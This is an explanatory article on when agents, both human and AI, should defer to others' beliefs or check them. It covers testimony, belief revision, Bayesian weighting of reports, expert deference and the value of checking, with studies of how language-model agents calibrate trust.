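# Taking Beliefs and Goals on Trust: When Agents Should Defer to Each Other, and How Deference Fails

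## What it means to take a belief on trust

An agent (a person, organisation or program that acts towards goals) takes a belief on trust when it adopts the belief because a source holds or states it, without examining the evidence. Most of what anyone believes about the world comes from other people. A woman who has never measured the distance to the sun or looked at her own blood under a microscope still has beliefs about both, because she read about the first and a doctor told her about the second. Philosophers study this as testimony, and economists and computer scientists encounter it wherever firms, markets or programs act on statements they have not verified. Taking beliefs on trust saves a great deal of work, but it also passes on the source's mistakes, and anyone who can corrupt the source can mislead everyone who relies on it.

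Suppose an ambulance driver has a patient in the back, and a river is rising beside the short road to the hospital. A colleague near the river radios that the short road is safe. The driver has only minutes and cannot see the water herself, so she takes the short road.

The everyday phrase "she trusts him" could cover several different things between these two people. He could send her a photograph of the bridge with the water a metre below it, which would let her judge the evidence for herself and would be just as useful if he had no opinion about the road. He actually sends a report, which states that something is so without giving the evidence, and when she believes it she adopts his belief. If he also promises to keep other cars off the bridge until she has crossed, she relies on him to carry out a task, and he can fail at that even if everything he said about the water was true. If he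 asks her to collect his injured neighbour on the way, and she makes that errand her own, she has adopted one of his goals.

A driver defers to someone about a road when she lets his judgment replace hers. If she had doubts about the road and his report only slightly reduces them, she has taken it into account without deferring to him.

### Competence and sincerity

The colleague can mislead her by being wrong about the river or by saying something he doesn't believe. Trust in a source therefore usually has two parts, competence and sincerity. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, 1999), an account of a workshop on deception and trust among software agents, presents precise definitions of both by the computer scientist Robert Demolombe. A source is sincere towards a listener when it believes what it tells that listener. It is credible, Demolombe's word for competent, when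 what it believes is true. If I stands for "he informs her that the road is safe", B for "he believes that the road is safe" and p for "the road is safe", then sincerity is the rule that I implies B, and credibility is the rule that B implies p. She must accept both rules to conclude from his statement that the road is safe, because the first lets her infer his belief from his statement and the second lets her infer that his belief is true.

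Demolombe also defined two converse properties. A vigilant source believes p whenever p is true, and a co-operative source tells the listener what it believes. Together they make silence informative. If the road had flooded, the colleague would have noticed and said so, so his silence implies that it has not flooded. People often rely on this reasoning, for instance when they drive down a road because nobody has warned them against it. It requires more than a truthful source. An honest man who knows the river well but has fallen asleep in his car may still hold no false beliefs about it, but his silence is no evidence that the road is clear.

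Carelessness, like lying, can make people lose trust in a source, even when its information is correct. In 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq that turned out to have copied work by the researcher Ibrahim al-Marashi. Colin Powell, then the US Secretary of State, drew on the dossier in making the case for war. Origgi (2008) calls this a very lucky case of "blind" trust in expertise, since later checks confirmed al-Marashi's material. The public still lost confidence. Using the philosopher Bernard Williams's terms, Origgi attributes this more to a lack of accuracy than to a lack of sincerity, because people had the impression that nobody had seriously looked for evidence.

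Competence varies with the subject. A colleague who knows the river may know nothing about drug doses, so it would be odd to give him one score for both. *Trusting the Messenger because of the Message* (Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 2013) models trust in a source as consisting of the source's sincerity and its competence in particular domains. Philosophers similarly treat trust in general as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and regard plain "A trusts B" as the rarer case.

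Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defines trustworthiness more narrowly still, for a single assertion on a single occasion. As a first approximation, she counts a speaker as trustworthy about P if, were the speaker to assert P on that occasion, P would be true. She rejects a weaker condition, that either the speaker does not assert P or P is true. Anybody meets that condition whenever P happens to be true. A colleague who tossed a coin and radioed "safe" would meet it on every dry day. Trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker, so that a listener can normally establish it only by knowing something about the speaker's character and circumstances.

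### Trusting someone to act and trusting someone to inform

Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi distinguish trusting an agent to carry out a task from trusting the sources of one's beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) give the fullest analysis of the first kind in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. On their account, an agent with a goal trusts another agent when it believes that the other agent can do what the goal requires, that the other agent will do it, and that relying on the other agent is necessary or at least better than not doing so. If the other agent has intentions of its own, the belief that it will act consists of two beliefs, that it intends to do the task and that it will not change its mind.

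They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the truster's certainty in each of these beliefs. If the driver is 95 per cent sure that circumstances will let her colleague hold back the traffic, 90 per cent sure that he is able to, and 80 per cent sure that he will, her degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. This assumes that the factors are independent, which is questionable, because a man who doubts his own ability may also be more likely to give up.

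Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote their paper largely to argue against keeping only the overall figure of 0.68 and discarding its components, as an economist might. Two helpers with the same overall figure can need opposite responses, because poor circumstances call for barriers and guarantees, while weak motivation calls for work on the helper. The components also determine what information is worth asking for. In their example, an anxious father whose daughter will be walked home by a schoolmate asks his son what the boy is like, not how probable it is that the boy will assault her.

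The two kinds of trust overlap, since informing somebody is itself a task that a source can do well or badly, willingly or not. *Trust on information sources*, by Sapienza, Falcone and Castelfranchi, starts from the claim that trust in a source is one kind of social trust. Competence and sincerity are then the ability and the disposition that informing requires. The distinction is still useful because the failures look different. When the colleague fails to hold back the traffic, the driver meets cars on the bridge, whereas a false report looks like a true one until somebody tests it. Trust in performers also often rests on trust in sources. For example, the driver may believe that her colleague can manage traffic only because a dispatcher once said so.

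### Trust as not asking

Many philosophers would object that some of this is mere reliance, not trust. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay set the terms of the modern debate, held that failed trust can leave a person betrayed, while failed reliance, as on an alarm clock that breaks, leaves a person only disappointed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. She explained the difference by saying that to trust people is to count on them to act out of goodwill, and not from fear or habit. Katherine Hawley, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets beside Baier's, explains the difference by commitment. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's surplus lunch merely relies on that colleague, but once the two have agreed to eat together, a day without lunch calls for an apology.

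Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts Baier's test and finds that many things besides people meet it. Climbers speak of trusting a rope. Earthquake survivors write that the ground betrayed them, although they still had to rely on it afterwards. Nguyen argues that they lost the ability to stand on it without thinking. He experienced something similar after a head-on car crash. His opinion of the average driver's goodwill stayed the same, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind.

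Trust in this sense is an attitude of not questioning. An agent that trusts a source on some subject is disposed to accept what the source says and to turn aside questions about whether to accept it. Neither disposition is absolute. If a friend with an encyclopedic memory for films probably got a cast list wrong, Nguyen would question that claim but still trust the friend about films. Trust also comes in degrees, and having good reasons to trust something does not automatically produce it. A novice climber may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still worry halfway up the wall. In one training method, such climbers jump off repeatedly until they find falling boring.

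Nguyen thinks agents need such an attitude because they are finite. Nobody has the attention to re-examine everything they depend on, and a climber who keeps checking the rope climbs badly. People also rely on their own earlier conclusions in this way. Someone who decides in the morning to cook a stir-fry buys the vegetables in the evening without reconsidering the decision, and a long chain of reasoning is possible only because the reasoner accepts earlier conclusions from memory without the arguments for them. Trusting other people means accepting their conclusions in the same way. The Royal Society took as its motto in 1660 *Nullius in verba*, "on no one's word". The essay *Trust*, on the AI Alignment Forum, reasonably rejects the hope that one person could live by that motto in every field of knowledge.

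Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside Baier's, and he is more confident that the attitude exists than he is in his detailed account of it. It is more useful than Baier's for studying deference, because whether the ambulance driver stops to question her colleague's report determines whether she repeats his mistake. Whether she would feel betrayed if the road turned out to be under water matters to their friendship.

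### Whether there is anything to decide

In *On Trust* (2023), John Wentworth argues that most talk of trust is confused. He objects to the word "decided" in "I decided to trust her" because beliefs should follow from prior beliefs and new evidence. If there seems to be room left for a decision, something has probably gone wrong. When somebody makes a claim, he asks what process led them to make it and whether that process tends to produce true claims. In his hypothetical example, Alice tells him that a drug prevents pancreatic cancer. If she got this from a news story, he mostly ignores it, since the reporter probably misread a weak study. If she is the sort of friend who checks the methods and statistics of papers, he treats her claim as strong evidence.

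Wentworth's best interpretation of the ordinary word "trust" is a contract in which Alice promises to tell the truth, the listener promises to believe her, and the listener punishes her if she turns out to be wrong. He rarely thinks this contract is worth having. Many people can't reliably tell the truth because they are poor judges of what is true. The penalty is vague, and proving a claim false takes a lot of work. Worst of all, the contract gives Alice a motive to hide her mistake once she discovers it.

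Several readers replied in the comments that trusting is something one does. One takes "I decided to trust her" to mean deciding to defer to her claims without looking into them much, because looking would take a lot of time or effort and she is likely enough to be right. Another describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and notes that someone who is 95 per cent sure of a person's good faith still has to choose between a plan that works well if the person is acting in good faith and one that protects against the 5 per cent chance that they aren't. Similarly, the ambulance driver may not be able to choose how confident she is that the road is safe, but she can weigh the advantages and drawbacks of spending four minutes walking down to look at the water, and decide whether to do it.

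The reply answers the charge that nothing remains to decide, and it leaves Wentworth's rule for belief intact. But it also reveals a drawback of his method. Asking what process produced a claim requires knowing or finding out something about that process, and the driver has no time to ask her colleague where he was standing. The two questions are also connected. An agent's decisions about checking (testing reports against evidence that does not come from their source) shape its beliefs, because an agent that never checks will never find the evidence that would have changed its mind.

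### Programs that depend on one another

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, usually computer programs, that work in a shared environment and affect one another's results, often by exchanging messages. Researchers built trust into such systems well before the present generation of AI. Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, used a standard test in which programs compete as appraisers of paintings. Each program appraises paintings from some historical eras better than others and receives more paintings than it can appraise, so it must buy opinions from rivals, which may lie. Their program trusted a rival's opinion only if the rival had answered more than 90 per cent of its past requests, seemed sincere, and had a good enough record for the painting's era.

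An LLM agent is a newer kind of program built around a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to continue any text it receives. The model writes an action, such as a web search, code to run or a message to another agent, then receives the result and writes the next action. Developers often put several agents in a team, where one divides up the job and the others do the parts.

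Agents in these teams must often accept one another's work unread. A model can take in only so much text at once, and reading each page takes time and money. A coordinating agent that rereads the two hundred documents its helper has just read gains nothing from having a helper. So it receives half a page of conclusions, which is a report in the same sense as the colleague's radio message. The helper may have built that half page from other agents' summaries. Nguyen describes the same layering among people. A patient who relies on a doctor also relies on the researchers the doctor has read, on their statisticians, and on the engineers who built their instruments, mostly without knowing they exist. Trust between programs here means that one program acts on another's output without checking it each time, and implies nothing about feelings.

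### When deference is uncritical

None of this makes deference a fault, and the driver who took the short road may have been right to take it. Her deference is uncritical if it would have continued even had the colleague's record, motives or competence given her reason to stop. Her behaviour on the day cannot settle this, because the definition depends on what she would have done in other circumstances. Two drivers might hear the same message and take the same road, though one would have hesitated had she known that the colleague had been wrong about the last two floods, was ten miles from the river, or stood to gain from her taking that road. The other would have gone anyway, so only she defers uncritically, even though both arrive at the same time if the road is dry. As the Iraq dossier showed, a good outcome does not excuse uncritical deference.

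Philosophers of testimony disagree about how much evidence a listener needs before believing a speaker. Fricker argues against the view that a listener may presume any speaker trustworthy, without evidence, unless something special counts against it. She calls this view a charter for the gullible. Some of its defenders accept part of her objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a version on which the listener must also watch for signs that a report is false and react to any that appear. A listener who does this can accept a stranger's directions without a second thought and still not be deferring uncritically.

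The boundary is not sharp. Someone who trusts, in Nguyen's sense, sets aside some considerations that would otherwise count against a belief, and trusting would save no effort if they didn't. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, and then secretly follows the friend's car the whole way, has stopped trusting. An agent can therefore ignore small doubts and still defer critically, as long as a serious enough doubt would change its mind. How serious the doubt must be depends on what is at stake. This is easier to test in a program than in a person, whose response we can usually only guess at. An experimenter can run the same agent on the same task again, change only what it knows about the source's record, and see whether it still accepts the report.

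## How a trusted report changes what an agent believes

When the colleague radios that the short road is safe, the driver has to combine his report with what she already believes. If she trusts him completely about the river, she can take his word. If she trusts him only on some matters, or only to a degree, she needs a finer rule, which requires her to know more about him.

### Taking the source's word

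On the simplest rule, an agent believes p if a source that it trusts on p tells it that p. The computer scientist Churn-Jung Liau built a formal logic around this rule in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003). It is a modal logic, which means that it adds symbols for attitudes to the usual symbols for "and", "not" and "if". Liau uses B for believing, I for receiving information from someone, and T for trusting someone's judgment. With d for the driver and c for her colleague, his central axiom is:

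(B_d I_dc p ∧ T_dc p) → B_d p

Under Liau's rule, if the driver believes her colleague has told her that p, and she trusts him on p, then she believes p. Demolombe's rules about sincerity and credibility lead to the same conclusion in two steps, by way of what the colleague believes. Liau's rule omits the colleague's beliefs and uses a single symbol, T, for everything that makes her willing to accept his statement. Because T applies to a particular statement, she can trust him about the road without trusting him about drug doses.

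*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) refines this approach. In its logic, anyone who trusts a body of data believes that any conclusion others reach by trusting the same data is true. The axioms guarantee truth only for beliefs that don't rest on trust.

Plain adoption works well when only one source reports on a given matter. If a second trusted colleague radios that the road is flooded, the driver who follows the rule ends up believing both p and not-p. She has to stop trusting one of the colleagues, and the rule doesn't specify which.

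### Believing the part that the source can judge

A single statement can cover both things the source understands and things it doesn't. *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2015) describes a patient who sees a doctor because she has trouble breathing. The doctor tells her that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. A sensible patient believes the diagnosis and ignores the appraisal, which she couldn't do if her only options were to accept or reject the whole statement.

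Hunter and Booth start from the possible states of the world. There are four here, since the patient may be ill or well and the jewel may be real or fake. For each source, the patient keeps a partition, which sorts the states into groups. She trusts the source to tell apart states in different groups, but not states in the same group. Her partition for the doctor has two groups, the states in which she is ill and the states in which she is well.

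When the agent receives a report, she takes every state in which it is true and adds the other states from the same groups. She then picks the states she finds most plausible from this larger set, using a ranking she already had. This last step is ordinary belief revision, in which an agent takes in new information while giving up as little as possible of her earlier beliefs.

Suppose the patient starts out believing that she is well and that the jewel is real. She ranks next the states in which she is wrong about one of these things, and last the state in which she is wrong about both. The method then gives these results:

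| The doctor's report | States that fit it | States after widening | What the patient then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is ill | ill and real; ill and fake | the same two | ill, and the jewel is real |
| The jewel is fake | ill and fake; well and fake | all four | well, and the jewel is real |
| She is ill and the jewel is fake | ill and fake | ill and real; ill and fake | ill, and the jewel is real |

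The bottom row is the case that plain adoption gets wrong. The doctor's statement fits only one state, but widening brings back the state in which the jewel is real, and the patient prefers that one.

Widening stops the doctor from convincing the patient that the jewel is fake, but whether she still believes it is a diamond depends on how she ranked the possibilities before he spoke. If she found all three states other than her starting belief equally plausible, his statement would leave her with no opinion about the jewel. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) uses a flat ranking of this kind and still has the patient believe that the jewel is real, which doesn't follow. The ranking in the 2015 paper fixes this error.

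The method also combines sources. If the doctor says the patient is ill and a jeweller says the stone is fake, she widens each report using the partition for its source and keeps the states that both widened reports allow, so she believes both. If she trusts two sources on the same question and they contradict each other, no states remain. For such cases, Hunter and Booth replace each partition with a number for each pair of states that measures how strongly she trusts the source to tell them apart. She then believes the more trusted report.

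An agent that follows this method can accept a source's "no" on a question but reject its "yes". Hunter and Booth (2018), in *Trust as a precursor to belief revision*, give the example of a lamp that is bright with two good batteries, dim with one and off with none. You supply one battery, which you believe is good, and an adversary supplies the other and tests the lamp in private. You believe him if he says his battery is dead, but not if he says it works, because he may have seen a dim light that came from your battery. You would believe him if he said both batteries work, since that means he saw a bright light. He may therefore do better by saying something other than what he wants you to believe, and Hunter and Booth confirm that sources can sometimes gain by misleading such an agent.

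A partition records only what the listener believes about the source's expertise, and she may be wrong. A doctor might also know about jewels, for example. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) extends the method to sources whose expertise the listener doesn't know. In its example, Dr A and Dr B disagree about whether a patient has a certain condition. The listener then learns that Dr A had earlier ruled out the same condition in another patient, but a blood test showed that this patient had it. She now has reason to doubt Dr A on this condition and to side with Dr B, even though the two patients have no connection to each other. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and that their expertise stays the same from case to case, so every false report counts as evidence that the source lacks expertise.

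Language models also limit trust by subject, though not strictly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested six models on speakers with a record of accurate statements, for instance about river levels. Five of the models extended this trust to the speaker's claims about other natural causes but mostly withheld it when the speaker invoked a spirit. A good record added 25 to 27 points to natural claims, but only 5 to 9 points to spiritual ones.

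### Weighing the report

The patient in Hunter and Booth's example either believes a part of the report outright or ignores it. Most trust is less absolute. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for learning from evidence, lets a report move a belief by an amount that depends on how good the source is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. "Prior" means before the report and "posterior" means after it. The fraction on the right is how often the source would make this report if the statement were true, divided by how often the source would make it if the statement were false.

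Suppose the ambulance driver, having seen the rain, gives the short road a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Her colleague's reliability is 0.9, so he reports "safe" for 90 per cent of safe roads and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Her prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A report of "safe" multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so her posterior odds are about 3.86, which is a probability of 3.86/4.86, or about 0.79.

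With plain adoption, she would believe that the road is safe and ignore the remaining 21 per cent chance of a flood, which matters a great deal if the long road would take only five minutes longer. She would also ignore what she thought beforehand, although the same report would have taken her to almost 99 per cent if she had started at 90 instead of 30. And she would have no use for further reports, although a second colleague, equally reliable and looking at the river independently, would raise her from 79 to 97 per cent by agreeing with the first, or return her to exactly 30 by disagreeing.

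The effect of a report depends on how many times more likely the source is to make it when it is true than when it is false, and a source's overall reliability can be a poor guide to that ratio. A cautious colleague who calls a road safe only when he is very sure might do so for half of the safe roads and 1 per cent of the flooded ones. On roads like this one he is right about 84 per cent of the time, which is worse than 90 per cent. But when he does radio "safe", his report multiplies her odds that the road is safe by 50 and raises her confidence to about 96 per cent. A report from a colleague who calls every road safe multiplies her odds by 1, so she learns nothing from it.

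Language models can give a report more weight than its source's accuracy justifies. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, hints about multiple-choice questions from sources with a stated accuracy. If there are four possible answers, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise equally likely to name any of the wrong answers, its hint should multiply the odds of the answer it names by 3r/(1 − r). At an accuracy of 25 per cent, which is pure guessing, this factor is 1, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25 per cent, the hint should count against the answer. On average, both models moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance, in effect giving an answer some credit just because somebody had suggested it.

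Bayes' rule also requires an agent to know how likely a source is to tell the truth. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, points out that people who use the rule commonly assume the agent knows this, though it often doesn't. Guessing one number for every source can be worse than not using the rule. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared ways for LLM agents to store claims that may conflict. A memory that applied Bayes' rule with the same fixed reliability for every claim scored 67.1, while a memory that always adopted the newest claim scored 73.5. When every claim came with a reliability that reflected how trustworthy its source really was, the Bayesian memory scored 100 and the other 74.3.

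### Deferring to all of someone's opinions

So far the source has made one statement at a time, but an adviser often has probabilities for many things, such as how high the river will rise and when, and you may want to defer to all of them. The obvious way to do this is what philosophers call Reflection. On the supposition that the adviser holds a certain set of opinions, you adopt them. If you learn that she gives rain a 70 per cent chance, you give it a 70 per cent chance too.

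Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why Reflection fails for "modest" experts, who aren't sure of their own expertise. Suppose you want to defer to whichever of two hydrologists, Ana and Ben, is the better judge of rivers, and Ana is 70 per cent sure that she is. Now suppose that it is Ana. On that supposition, you must be 100 per cent sure that she is the better judge. But Reflection requires you to adopt all of her opinions, including her 70 per cent confidence that she is the better judge. You can't do both, so if Reflection were the right account of deference, nobody could defer to an expert who might doubt her own expertise, and plainly people do.

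A popular repair, New Reflection, tells you to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. You would ask what Ana would think once her doubts about herself were settled. This removes the contradiction, but it also allows deference to experts who are reliably wrong. A forecaster might always give an 80 per cent chance to whichever outcome is false. If she learned her own forecast, she could reverse it to find the truth, and so could you. You therefore satisfy New Reflection with respect to her, although you would be foolish to act on her forecasts as they stand.

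Dorst and colleagues define deferring to an expert as preferring, for any choice you might face, that it be made with her probabilities rather than your own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. She must act on your goals, so the definition sets aside the worry that she might want something different from you. The forecaster who is always wrong fails this test, but a modest expert can pass it. Suppose you are undecided about whether there will be a flood, and you know that the expert will give a flood a 90 per cent chance if one is coming and a 20 per cent chance if not. Her probabilities will be closer to the truth than yours either way, so you would do well to let her choose.

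They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, if you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate must be at least t as well:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

You don't have to match the expert's estimate, but you do have to end up on the same side of the threshold. This condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions, because Dorst and colleagues found a case in which someone follows an expert in this way on every yes-or-no question but should still refuse to let her decide whether to take a gamble. The gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three states is actual. The expert would favour the gamble under every opinion she might hold, while the person deferring expects to lose 0.26 on it.

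Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting her to do better on only one popular measure, the squared distance from the truth, doesn't guarantee that you should let her decide.

Most experts deserve deference only on some questions, and there the difference between total trust and Reflection appears even when the expert has no doubts about herself. Dorst and colleagues give an example with numbers, which one can tell as a story about a haulier and a flood forecaster. The forecaster gives a road a 100, 60 or 0 per cent chance of being dry. The haulier thinks four things equally likely:

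- She will say 100 per cent and the road will be dry.
- She will say 60 per cent and it will be dry.
- She will say 60 per cent and it will flood.
- She will say 0 per cent and it will flood.

She is overconfident, since roads that she gives a 60 per cent chance of being dry are dry only half the time. When the haulier hears "60 per cent", he should therefore think 50, which violates Reflection. But he still totally trusts her about the road, because his probability rises to two thirds if he learns only that she said at least 60 per cent, and falls to one third if he learns only that she said at most 60 per cent.

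Suppose he is offered a job that earns £100 if the road is dry and costs £140 if it floods. With an even chance of either, he would expect to lose £20, so on his own he would turn it down and make nothing. The forecaster would accept it for him whenever she said 100 or 60 per cent. Accepting at 60 per cent would be a mistake, but the sure gains at 100 per cent outweigh it, and he would make £15 on average by letting her decide. He would make £25 on average if he corrected her forecast and then decided for himself, because he would take the job only when she said 100 per cent. So an adviser can be better than you at deciding, and you can still improve on her decision once you have heard her forecast.

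There is a limit to how overconfident she can be before he should stop deferring to her. Suppose she said 90 per cent where she now says 60, and the roads were still dry only half the time. She would accept jobs that earn £100 and risk £700. He would lose £125 on average by letting her decide, so he should make such decisions himself.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The haulier improves on the forecaster by using what he knows about her. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener should also keep using what she knows about the question. According to Linda Zagzebski's preemption view, an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons for and against it. On this view, a patient who learns her doctor's diagnosis should stop counting her own hunch about her throat. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total-evidence view, which holds that the listener should weigh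 the authority's testimony, which may be very strong evidence, with the rest of her evidence.

Zagzebski's main argument, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose that on questions like the one about the road, the driver is right 70 per cent of the time and her colleague 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 such cases, both are right in 63, only the colleague is right in 27, only the driver in 7, and neither in 3. She is right 90 times if she always takes his answer, but only 80 times if she keeps her own in half of their disagreements. So she does worse if she gives his answer extra weight but sometimes overrules it than if she lets it replace hers entirely.

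Arnon Keren objects that she could suspend judgment when they disagree. She would then be wrong only 3 times in 100, while he is wrong 10 times. But she would have no answer in the 34 cases where they disagree, though he is right in 27 of them, and an ambulance driver has to choose a road. Lackey suggests deferring unless one is certain the authority is mistaken. That helps only if the listener can recognise the authority's mistakes, and someone who can do this reliably is arguably the better judge in those cases.

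The argument is convincing about which answer to choose, but it doesn't show how confident to be in that answer. When the driver and her colleague agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95 per cent. When they disagree, he is right in 27 out of 34, or about 79 per cent, which is the figure that Bayes' rule gave for the driver who started at 30 per cent. If his view replaced her reasons entirely, she would be 90 per cent confident in both situations, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. The total-evidence view is therefore right that her own opinion should affect her confidence. Her opinion never changes which answer she picks, but it helps her decide when to watch for water.

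Adding her own reasons to his verdict is right only if her opinion rests on something that his doesn't. If he has already taken into account everything she knows, adding her reasons counts the same evidence twice, and preemption gives the better result. If she knows one thing that he doesn't, for instance because she has just seen a fire engine turn back from the short road, Adam Elga proposes a third option, which is to believe what her adviser would believe if he knew it too. She may not be able to work that out, so the practical course is to radio him about the fire engine and ask again.

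### An absurd statement from a good authority

The two views differ most when an excellent authority says something absurd. In an example that both sides discuss, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's judgment replaces all of the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to refuse. Critics of preemption call this blind trust.

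Zagzebski replies that the patient's belief that she shouldn't take so many pills is more likely to be true than her belief that the doctor is a good guide to her health. She should therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority on this point. Lackey doubts that the patient could reach this conclusion, because on the preemption view the reasons she would need no longer count. A defender can answer that those reasons no longer count on the question of how many pills to take, but that the patient may still use them to judge whether the doctor deserves deference. This answer lets her avoid taking the pills, but it concedes much of what was at issue, because her final belief about the pills now depends on her own evidence about them.

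Averaging the two opinions doesn't solve the problem either. If the patient gives the doctor's opinion 95 per cent of the weight, and the doctor is 99 per cent sure that the patient should take the pills, the patient ends up 94 per cent sure. Averaging gives a sensible result only if she gives the doctor's opinion less weight after hearing the advice.

Bayes' rule can produce that result if the patient is uncertain about the doctor as well as the pills. Suppose that before she hears the advice, she thinks it has a one in a million chance of being right. She is 99 per cent sure that the doctor is sound today, which means right 999 times in 1,000 on yes-or-no questions, and sees a 1 per cent chance that something has gone wrong and the doctor's answers are no better than coin tosses. The advice then raises her belief in the pills only to about 1 in 6,000, and her confidence that the doctor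 is sound drops from 99 per cent to about 17 per cent. People seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first lowered their opinion of a source that reported something unlikely, as a Bayesian model of reliability predicts.

An improbable statement isn't always absurd in this sense. When a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets, readers rightly believe it, even though that number had only a one in a million chance of winning. A paper that made a mistake would very rarely print that particular number, so P(report if false) is tiny too. The pills are different because mistakes easily produce that report. If a doctor means 4 and types 4.000, losing the decimal point turns it into 4000, and that happens far more often than a patient needs 4,000 pills.

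## When deferring is better than checking

The driver can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to believe her colleague, but she still has to choose between acting on his report at once and walking down to look at the water first. That choice also depends on how much she would lose if he were wrong and how much time and effort the walk would take.

### What a check is worth

Let r be the probability that the report is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. If the driver defers, her expected loss, meaning her average loss over many cases like this one, is (1 − r)L. If she checks, she pays c in effort and d in delay whatever she finds. With probability v, the check exposes a false report in time for her to avoid the loss. Some of the original risk remains, so her expected loss is c + d + (1 − v)(1 − r)L. Comparing the two, she should check only if

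v(1 − r)L > c + d

The left-hand side is what the check is worth, and the right-hand side is what it costs.

Suppose r is 0.95, L is 100, v is 0.9 and c is 3, and she is in no hurry, so d is 0. The expected benefit of checking is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. That is more than c + d, which is 3, so she should check. If the patient then gets worse and d rises to 2, the expected benefit is still 4.5 but c + d is 5, so she should defer.

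Both answers depend on her being right about her colleague's reliability. If only 80 per cent of his reports are really true, the check was worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 100, or 18. Her expected loss is 20 if she defers and 7 if she pays for the check, so deferring leaves her 13 worse off on average.

The patient's condition gave her more to lose by checking, but it didn't make her colleague more reliable. The two are easy to confuse because either can be a reason to take someone's word. With these figures and no deadline, she should defer only to a source that is right more than 96.7 per cent of the time. The deadline lowers that threshold to 94.4 per cent, so she can defer to a colleague who is right 95 per cent of the time, but not to one who is right 80 per cent of the time. A deadline can also reduce v, because a check that finishes after she has had to leave is no use to her.

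In the formula, r is the probability that this particular report is true, given everything she knows. The driver who had seen the rain was only 79 per cent sure of the road after her colleague's report, although his reliability was 0.9. She should therefore use 0.79 for r, which makes the check worth about 18.5.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check prevents a loss only if its result could make the agent act differently. Suppose a landslide has blocked the long road, and the patient will die without surgery in the next half-hour. The driver would then try the short road even if she thought it was probably flooded. Walking down to the water can't help her, so v is 0 and the check is worth nothing, even if her colleague's reports are no better than guesses.

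Decision theorists call the worth of a check its value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies the idea to communication between people and AI agents, traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that if a check is scored instead by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action, the score is never positive. Good news lowers the estimated risk of a fixed plan and bad news raises it, and on average the two cancel out. Subtracting the resources the check uses then leaves a score of zero or less, so a program that scored checks this way would never check anything.

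A check can also be useful only in combination with another. If the driver would change her plan only after two separate witnesses reported water, asking just one would not help her. Wang and colleagues' program therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

The formula for the driver assumed that a check never condemns a true report, and that she can avoid the loss for free once she knows a report is false. Wang and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their example, an AI agent is about to send a parcel to an address that a user gave it sixty days ago. It can send the parcel, confirm the address first, or decline to send it. To put numbers on their model, suppose the address has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, declining costs 20, and confirming costs 3 and gives the right answer nine times in ten. The best choice then depends on what a lost parcel would cost:

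- Below about 129, the agent should send it without confirming the address.
- Between about 129 and 2,840, it should confirm first.
- Above about 2,840, it should decline without confirming.

The most valuable parcels are not worth checking because the confirmation is fallible. After a positive answer, there is still a 0.6 per cent chance that the address is wrong. For a parcel worth 3,000, that leaves an expected loss of about 17, so even then going ahead would be better than declining by less than the 3 that the confirmation costs. If the confirmation were always right, it would be worth making however valuable the parcel was.

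The agent knows the same things about the address in all three cases, so it could not decide what to do from any score of the address's trustworthiness. In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues compared their program with a fixed checking policy that had the same information. Neither approved a harmful action. Their program spent 34 per cent less on checks and allowed 44 per cent of actions, while the fixed policy allowed 39 per cent. On a second set of tasks, the program spent 21 per cent less on checks but completed slightly fewer tasks.

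### How well language models choose

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models make such choices well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it, or pay for a safe alternative. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, from resolving conflicting advice to sharing information in confidence. Chu and Huang specified every probability and cost in each scenario, so they could calculate the best decision at every point, taking into account the value of what the model would learn for later decisions.

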